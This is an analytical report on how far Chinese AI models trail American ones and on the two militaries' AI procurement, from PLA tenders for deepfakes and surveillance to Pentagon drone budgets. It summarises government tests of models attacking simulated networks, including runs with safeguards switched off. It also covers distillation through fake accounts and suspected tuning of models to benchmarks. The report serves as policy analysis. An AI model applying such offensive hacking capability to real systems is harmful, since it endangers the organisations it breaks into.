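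Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where the difference between two players predicts how often each will win. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

**leader's expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))**

With a difference of 39 points, voters would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons and the Chinese model's in about 44.

The percentage has no such meaning, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, yet the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would raise it to 8.4%.

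Expected wins also show more clearly how far China has caught up on this measure. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000. With that gap, voters would have chosen GPT-4 at least about 85% of the time. By February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 trailed the leading American model by only five points, so voters would have chosen each about half the time.

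However, Arena measures which answers people prefer. If both models can handle a request, the vote depends on tone and layout, and many everyday requests are easy for any frontier model. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to the site, partly by testing variants they never disclose. Stanford HAI's statement that the gap "has effectively closed" is reasonable for ordinary conversation but too strong as a judgment about capability.

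### How analysts read a lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. To measure it, analysts plot the best score of each country's models over time, take the Chinese score on a given day, and find the date when American models were last at that level. The lag is the time between the two dates.

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind US ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). It treats scores within one point of each other as equal and calculates the lag for every day with data. The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model surpassed it in May 2024. The shortest was four months, and the average from 2023 to the end of 2025 was seven. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year.

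The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. In a second study, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Because every score has a margin of error, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if the model beat an older closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which gave an average lag of four months. The average rose to six months when the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

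Even if the lag stays constant in months, the difference in what the models can do may also grow. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, models from a country seven months behind can complete tasks less than a third as long as the longest the leader's models can handle.

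### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or three to six

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and estimates of how far it lags behind leading US models differ by as much as five months. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

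CAISI's method comes from school testing. Item response theory treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

**probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)**

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is higher by 1. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These differences are much larger than any in the Arena ratings, even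 though Opus 4.6 was the Arena leader.

The individual benchmarks show where V4 falls behind:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
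| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's V4 is close to the American models on well-known public tests, and sometimes ahead of Opus 4.6, but it falls far behind on puzzles and programming tasks that developers could not have seen in advance. DeepSeek mostly reported the flattering results. Its own data would put V4 only two months behind the American models, so it was fairly candid to estimate a lag of three to six months in its paper.

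CAISI had found much the same pattern in November 2025 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. That model beat GPT-5 in one mathematics competition, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Chinese developers may be tuning their models to public tests. Meta faced accusations in 2025 of doing the same with Llama 4, which the company disputed.

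There are good reasons to be careful with CAISI's eight-month estimate. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. It gives five subjects equal weight, so hacking, one of V4's worst subjects, counts for a fifth of the result. Its formula also treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, whereas Epoch AI estimates this separately for each benchmark. In CAISI's favor, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is also close to Epoch AI's seven-month average. Six to eight months seems the best estimate for V4.

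### Kimi K3 and the fall from third place

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (learned values). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag with two different indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the Epoch index, where its score was still preliminary, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to AI agents and short programming tasks, which Moonshot had worked on heavily. The Epoch index takes more account of how hard each benchmark is, and Kimi K3 did poorly in advanced mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old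 OpenAI model. Moonshot's own announcement listed 35 benchmarks, on which Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in 12. The list had no hacking tests and little serious mathematics.

These lags all measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. The time until Chinese models reach today's American level can be much longer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months later.

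The American frontier has since moved again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. If Moonshot keeps improving at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 found, it would reach 174 around November 2027. This rough extrapolation suggests that Moonshot is about a year from matching the current American record.

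By December 2026 no Chinese model was left in the Artificial Analysis top ten, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*, 2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and came twelfth, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Some of the increase is probably due to a change in the test, as Artificial Analysis had raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60%. The latest widening, from 12 points to 18, took little more than a month and came mostly from new American models. The top American score rose by seven points in that time, while the top Chinese score rose by one.

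Chinese models also lost some of their price advantage. In May, CAISI found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In December, according to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

### Hacking tests by the British and American governments

Governments have compared the two countries' models most closely on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model must build a working attack from a given software vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The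 American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The testers did not name the American models behind the average, so outsiders cannot tell how old they were or convert the difference into months. A separate AISI study, also from July, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's hacking index put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

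In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with one that Anthropic had released in June. AISI tested both in cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on one small network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close.

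With so few attempts, a difference of one success means nothing, and "comparable" is the most anyone can conclude. The networks also had no human defenders. Still, this is a big improvement for a company whose previous model had never taken full control of a target in July. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights, so the company may be able to build something stronger. (How readily the model agreed to attack is a question about safety rather than capability.)

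How close Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to the American frontier depends on which model it is compared with. Mythos 5 represented the frontier of closed models in June 2026, but it is not Anthropic's most capable model. Neither it nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. A week before the Kimi result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two newer OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. Moonshot had therefore matched the American frontier as it stood four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, which is consistent with AISI's earlier estimate.

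Unreleased models make the true lag harder to measure. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Every published estimate of the lag leaves out such delays. Chinese laboratories may also hold back models, but American companies have had more reason to, because of their newest systems' hacking abilities and legal uncertainty over releasing them. If American companies delay longer than Chinese ones, Chinese laboratories are further behind than a comparison of released models would show.

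### Chips, electricity and the American lead

The simplest explanation for the American lead is computing power. Developers need chips to train models, run experiments to improve the next ones, and serve customers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares count chips by location, so China's share excludes the many chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between some companies is even larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

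The shortage has limited DeepSeek, which admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, as Chris McGuire writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek had optimized the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly because Beijing wanted it to. If that report is right, the state steered a leading laboratory toward scarcer and weaker hardware. American officials say DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. DeepSeek's technical paper doesn't mention which chips it used. The supply of chips for running models may be improving. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its smaller V4.1 Flash model.

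China's ample electricity can partly make up for inefficient chips, because a data center can run more of them, but it needs enough chips to do so. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones do less work per unit of electricity. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

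Chinese laboratories partly got around the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) expects Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind.

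McGuire goes further and argues that closing every loophole would give the United States a lead of years, though nobody can test that yet. Chinese developers also keep finding ways to use fewer chips. McGuire himself says V4 handles very long texts with a fraction of the computing power its predecessor needed.

If the lag grows in 2027, the new rule may not be the reason. American laboratories increasingly use their own models to do research. At Anthropic, Claude now leads 26% of research and development work, up from less than 1%, and OpenAI's agents do 5.7 working days' worth of work per researcher each day, by Huxiu's figures. Automated research favors the country with more computing power, so it will be hard to separate its effect from that of the export controls.

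### Distillation, talent and the narrowness of the gap

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is surprising given the large difference in computing power. American companies and officials mostly attribute this to distillation, since training on a rival's answers takes far less computing power than discovering how to produce them.

The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, relying largely on information from OpenAI, concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation to build its model. Michael Horowitz writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that American companies have since alleged that Chinese developers used more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April 2026, a day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House formally accused Chinese actors of distillation on an industrial scale.

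These findings are good evidence that distillation happens, though most come from companies that compete with the accused. They don't establish how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. scaling01 looked for signs of it in the speed of progress and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the advantage of knowing which approaches already work, or training aimed at public benchmarks. Studying only the two fastest Chinese laboratories would also overstate how fast Chinese laboratories improve in general. scaling01 considers the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

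Limits on access to American models may soon provide a better test of whether distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. Laboratories can only distill models they can reach, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should stall at about the level of the last widely available American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results against Mythos 5 four months later count somewhat against that, but Moonshot could have learned from other American models, and the results cover only hacking.

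China also has the researchers to make progress of its own. V4's efficient design and Moonshot's quick progress are hard to explain without strong teams in China. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's figures, reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This doesn't prove that more talent stays in China, and many Chinese researchers still work in American laboratories.

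### Where "peer" fits, field by field

China is a peer if the term means a country that lags by months overall and leads in some fields. Most estimates from Epoch AI, two governments and DeepSeek itself put the backward-looking lag at four to eight months. China fits the term less well if it means a country that could take the lead soon. The United States has kept its lead through every Chinese release since 2023, and late 2026 has been a bad period for Chinese developers.

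How Chinese language models compare with American ones depends on the task. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, and Zhipu's GLM-5 was the best of these on Arena in March 2026. In competition mathematics, Chinese models are about level with American ones. In July, Kimi K3 topped a ranking for building web pages and shared the lead with Fable 5 in writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Chinese models are further behind in hacking, research mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles.

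China produces a large share of computer vision research, and its companies also perform well in the field. Chinese companies such as Yitu and SenseTime have placed at or near the top of the US government's face recognition tests since 2018, along with Japanese and French competitors. Lee's forecast was most accurate in computer vision, where Chinese police were also the most eager customers.

China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, and about nine times as many as the United States. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, though, so the count measures manufacturing strength more than AI. In ordinary homes, robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks, Stanford HAI reports. DJI, a Shenzhen company, also sells most of the world's civilian drones, but its market share reflects cheap,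 reliable hardware and is weak evidence of whether Chinese drones can navigate or choose targets without a pilot.

Driverless taxis are a fairer comparison because the software has to work on public roads. Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, completed 11 million fully driverless rides that year, or about 210,000 a week on average. The real gap is probably smaller, because Waymo's figure is a level it reached during the year, while Apollo Go's is an average over a year of rapid growth.

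## What military tenders and budgets show

A country can be strong in civilian AI, such as driverless taxis, while its army has hardly any useful AI. Military purchasing documents are better evidence of what each state wants, because a unit that invites bids has to describe the product and a ministry that requests money has to state the amount. PLA units post thousands of detailed requests, mostly for small projects, but no overall total, whereas the Pentagon publishes enormous totals that often reveal little about the software they pay for.

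### How an AI decision support system works

The US and Chinese militaries are both buying decision support systems. Suppose a navy wants one to find enemy warships in a busy strait. The system first collects satellite photographs, radar images taken through cloud, drone video, intercepted radio signals, and the position reports that most merchant ships broadcast for safety. Software then matches all of this by place and time and filters out noise. Errors can enter even at this stage. A ship may switch off its broadcast or send a false position, a clock that runs a few minutes slow puts a fast vessel kilometers from its real location, and a filter that removes waves from a radar image may also remove a small boat.

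Next, a computer vision model marks everything that looks like a ship and assigns each one a type and a confidence score. Even an accurate model produces many false alarms when warships are rare. Suppose the strait holds 1,000 ships, 10 of them warships, and the model recognizes 90% of the warships but mistakes 5% of the other ships for warships. It will flag 9 ships correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Accuracy also falls when ships or weather look different from those in the training images, and an enemy will try to make its ships harder to recognize with camouflage and decoys.

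Fusion then matches detections from different sensors that seem to show the same ship, and merges them. A common method averages the measured positions and gives more weight to the more precise sensor:

**combined position = (position A ÷ error A² + position B ÷ error B²) ÷ (1 ÷ error A² + 1 ÷ error B²)**

If a radar and a satellite photograph each have a typical error of 2 km, and the errors are unrelated, combining their positions reduces the error to about 1.4 km. This only works if both sensors detected the same ship. If they detected two ships 10 km apart, the software reports one ship in open water halfway between them, still with a stated error of 1.4 km. Fusion can also count one report twice, for example when a news article and a commercial database both repeat the same sighting.

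Tracking software links detections of each ship over time. Satellites pass overhead only at intervals, and a warship at 30 knots covers about 56 km in an hour, so after an hour without a sighting it could be anywhere in an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometers. The software predicts each ship's position from its last course and speed, then assigns the next detection to the nearest prediction. When two ships cross paths, the software may swap their labels and identify a ferry as a warship.

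Finally, the system ranks the tracks. A simple version multiplies the probability that a track is a warship by the ship's military value, then adjusts for urgency and for the weapons in range. People choose those values, and their choices can't be checked against the sensor data. Mistakes in earlier steps also affect the ranking. If four steps are each right 95% of the time, independently, all four are right only 81% of the time.

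The officer who decides is the last person who can catch these errors, but may also introduce new ones. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion when they are busy or cannot see the evidence behind it, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer with a few seconds per target is unlikely to check the original radar image.

Some systems inform strategy instead of targeting. They process news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or a foreign government's next move. Errors in these forecasts are harder to find because wars and crises are too rare to provide many test cases. Foreign governments can also plant stories to distort the forecasts.

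### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers selected these from a larger collection of procurement documents using keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese. The paper counts data collection, data labeling and hardware that might run AI as "AI-related", so some of the requests probably involve little AI.

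For high-level command, PLA units want software that searches the web for news, social media posts and business data, displays events on a map as they unfold, and predicts social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. For commanders in the field, one unit asked for a system to control more than 80 airborne platforms at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking. Units wanted to recognize camouflaged soldiers, follow objects across several video feeds, and help missiles distinguish a target from background clutter. A few units asked for software to assess damage, in one case from drone photographs.

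Probasco and colleagues found a cluster of requests about the sea. Units asked for models that recognize submarines from sonar data, improve the homing of torpedoes, and build 3D images of small underwater objects. Many other requests were only for mapping ordinary conditions, such as shipping traffic, currents, salinity, temperature and background noise. A navy needs this baseline to notice anything unusual, and layers of warm and cold water affect sonar's range. Fisheries scientists need much of the same data, so the researchers had to infer a military purpose from who the buyer was.

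In the space requests, units wanted to calculate satellites' orbits, detect changes in them, and observe high satellites from lower ones. These requests were short and are weaker evidence than the maritime ones. An "algorithm" for an orbit may be ordinary physics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor detects.

Other requests were for monitoring people. One unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses for a security system. Others asked for software that recognizes masked faces, or identifies someone from a side view with up to 97% accuracy. Units also wanted tools for phones and computers that could recover data from deleted apps, search payment records for gambling, detect the use of VPNs (software that gets around China's internet controls), and score staff for risk based on the websites where they had registered.

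The researchers could not always tell whether these tools were for watching soldiers or civilians. Gambling debts expose a soldier to blackmail, so any army might look for them. But one request specified storage for at least five million faces, and the PLA has only about two million members. Base security alone probably does not explain a database that large, although the buyer may have ordered more capacity than it needed.

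Several units wanted deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of people. One asked for a "fake sample library" built from material in at least ten languages, with tools to swap faces and generate speech. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wants to defend itself against fakes, and one request specified four detection models and three datasets for testing them.

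### Small budgets, short deadlines and mistrusted officers

Many of the contracts allow only three to six months, most of the budgets are small, and none of the requests is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, in which units order many cheap prototypes and quickly find out which ones work. Experimentation would also explain why the PLA describes sensitive projects so openly, since a company new to military work cannot bid on a project it has not heard of. Yet many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest startups.

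Every large military has more sensor data than its staff can read, which is reason enough to want decision support. Probasco and colleagues add, as a reason more specific to China, that the PLA's leaders doubt their officers' ability to make good decisions and see software as a way to compensate. They cite outside work for this, not the tenders, and word it more cautiously in their conclusions than in their summary. If they are right, the PLA has a safety problem, because the human in a decision support system is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, and an officer whose superiors trust the software more than they trust him will hesitate to overrule it.

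The researchers also worry that if Chinese leaders rely on software to interpret foreign events during a crisis, it might predict an attack based on an American signal that a diplomat would recognize as a warning. An American system could misinterpret a Chinese signal in the same way.

The study covers no classified tenders, so it probably misses the PLA's most important projects. It also gives no counts by task, because many documents were vague or covered several tasks. It shows that units asked for deepfakes, for example, but not how often. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because the RFPs are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to individual documents due to their sensitivity. The study is good evidence of what PLA buyers want but not of what the PLA can do, because it has no information on whether any product worked or whether a unit adopted it.

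### Who wins the contracts

An earlier study from the same center looked at which bidders won contracts. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. These contracts are a tiny part of China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. But the number of notices the PLA published rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

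In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them by what they said about their own ownership:

| Type of supplier | Number | Value of contracts with a known price | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
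| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts (764), but state-owned companies received 63% of the money. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the "Seven Sons" universities together won 114.

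Some companies without declared state owners still have close ties to the state. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for decision support. It began as a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build China's first mass voice-monitoring system. Sichuan Tengden, founded by a former engineer from a state aircraft institute, received large investments from two provincial-level governments and sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues describe that sale as one of the first times a company outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete weapons system.

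Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong and seven for Tsinghua. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build software that analyzes uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. That contract is a small sign that some PLA buyers care whether their systems are reliable.

These results show that hundreds of newer companies sell AI to the PLA, mostly in small amounts, which weakens the view that military-civil fusion exists mainly on paper. The number of new suppliers rose sharply between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion, but those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies generally. McFaul and colleagues say the cause of the rise is unclear. One could test whether the policy contributed by comparing companies in provinces that changed their procurement rules early with companies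 in provinces that changed them late.

The study also compares win rates by type of supplier. State-owned companies won 63% of their bids, and the other two groups won 61%. These similar rates don't establish that suppliers competed on equal terms, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders. The data omit small companies that lost badly, as well as contracts that the PLA awarded without a competition.

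### DeepSeek, Zhipu and the House report

PLA buyers now ask for well-known language models by name. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, and it includes Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several:

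- In October 2024 a unit wanted to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network.
- In January 2026 a unit sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system.
- In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to write software and build agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models, all on a network with no internet access.
- In July 2026 one notice specified DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records, and another specified DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" on a cyber range, where staff practice hacking.

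The committees did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notices are also weak evidence that the developers cooperate with the military, because a unit can run an open-weight model on a closed network without telling the developer. American companies such as Airbnb run Qwen on their own servers in the same way. In these cases the army appears to be adapting commercial products to its needs rather than steering what the companies build.

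An annex on Zhipu comes closer to showing cooperation. It reports that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees link the bureau to cyber espionage and signals intelligence, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between it and the company. According to IANS, the report did not reveal what the visitors discussed, so they may have come to buy a product, complain about one or commission a new one.

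A second annex covers state support for Chinese AI developers. In the foreword, the chairmen write that leading developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Such support would give officials influence over a company, but evidence of it doesn't show whether they used that influence to change the company's models.

Both chairmen are Republicans who want tighter federal restrictions on Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they drew on classified briefings as well as hearings and agency advisories, so outsiders cannot check all of their evidence. The procurement notices are more credible than the annex on Zhipu because they fit the pattern Probasco and colleagues had already found. In the reverse case, few people would be surprised if a Chinese committee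 reported that American military officers had visited OpenAI, since OpenAI has a Pentagon contract.

### American money goes mainly to drones

The largest American sums are for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 to fund autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack), DefenseScoop (2026) reports. Adding weapons that shoot down drones brings the total to about $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

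Most reports focused on one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It replaces Replicator, an earlier program to field cheap drones quickly, and its budget would rise from $225.9 million to about $54 billion. This roughly 240-fold increase overstates the growth in spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all uncrewed programs, including purchases, training and maintenance, many of which other offices used to fund. A better measure is total spending on drones and counter-drone technology, which would triple, according to ExecutiveGov.

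A tripling would still be remarkable if Congress agreed to it. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that most of the group's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon wants $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion budget to come that way. In its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) assigns $102.5 billion of this to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", the second-largest of eight categories. Like a Chinese tender, a budget request records what a buyer hopes to get.

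These figures don't show AI spending separately. The $53.6 billion request for drones and autonomy also covers airframes, batteries and repairs, and a drone that a soldier steers by hand may contain no AI. Even so, the request weakens the idea that the Pentagon is too small a customer to influence technology companies. It equals about 8% of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026, which is minor for a data center company but could be most of the market for a drone maker.

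The Pentagon spends far less on frontier models than it requests for drones and autonomy. Its four 2025 agreements, worth up to $200 million each, total at most about 1.5% of that request. Yet a single agreement at its ceiling would equal more than a third of the combined value of all the priced PLA contracts that McFaul and colleagues found. Both militaries adapt commercial products, but PLA units that want DeepSeek ask a contractor to install it, whereas the American developers are parties to the Pentagon's agreements and can negotiate terms.

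### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also reorganizing to use what it buys. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's 12th combatant command. The existing commands each run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. Hegseth wants the new one to have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment and develop careers as the Army and Navy do.

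Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners were to discuss the new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December 2026, send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. Congress has to authorize a new combatant command. If it does not act, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so Hegseth could probably build part of the organization anyway.

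According to the memo, the command's mission is producing large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The mission statement does not mention limits on autonomy, which a separate Pentagon directive covers.

Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Army's leaders had already ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on October 1, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. These plans show how much importance the Pentagon gives to drones, but they are little evidence of whether the drones will work.

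### The two portfolios side by side

| Purpose | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Requests ranging from forecasts of unrest to the tracking of ships | Maven Smart System, already in use |
| Drones and autonomy | Many awards, including drone simulators and swarm software | $53.6 billion requested for 2027 |
| Undersea detection | Many requests, with submarines a clear concern | No separate AI figure in the 2027 drone request |
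| Space | Requests to track satellites and work out what they can do | $11.7 billion requested for "space superiority", AI share unstated |
| Language models | Open-weight Chinese models on closed networks | Agreements of up to $200 million each with four laboratories |
| Influence operations | Requests for making and detecting deepfakes | Special Operations Command has sought deepfake tools |
| Monitoring of people | Requests to search phones, faces and online activity | Automated checks on people with security clearances |
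| New suppliers | Open tenders, often with a three-year rule | Defense Innovation Unit, which works with startups |

The most obvious contrast, between American drones and Chinese sensors, comes partly from what researchers have published. Probasco and colleagues deliberately left most Chinese requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later paper, whereas the American figures come from a budget specifically for them. Drones appear often in the Chinese contract awards that McFaul and colleagues studied. JOUAV, a drone company in Sichuan, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment.

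The American evidence also includes fewer unpleasant details, because a budget table doesn't describe individual projects. A procurement document that The Intercept examined in 2023 included a request from US Special Operations Command for deepfake technology to use in influence operations. A fair comparison would apply the same keywords and the same definition of "AI-related" to American solicitations for 2023 and 2024. Until someone does this, the absence of a Chinese-style request from the American record is weak evidence that the US military hasn't made one.

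### Regime type or different wars

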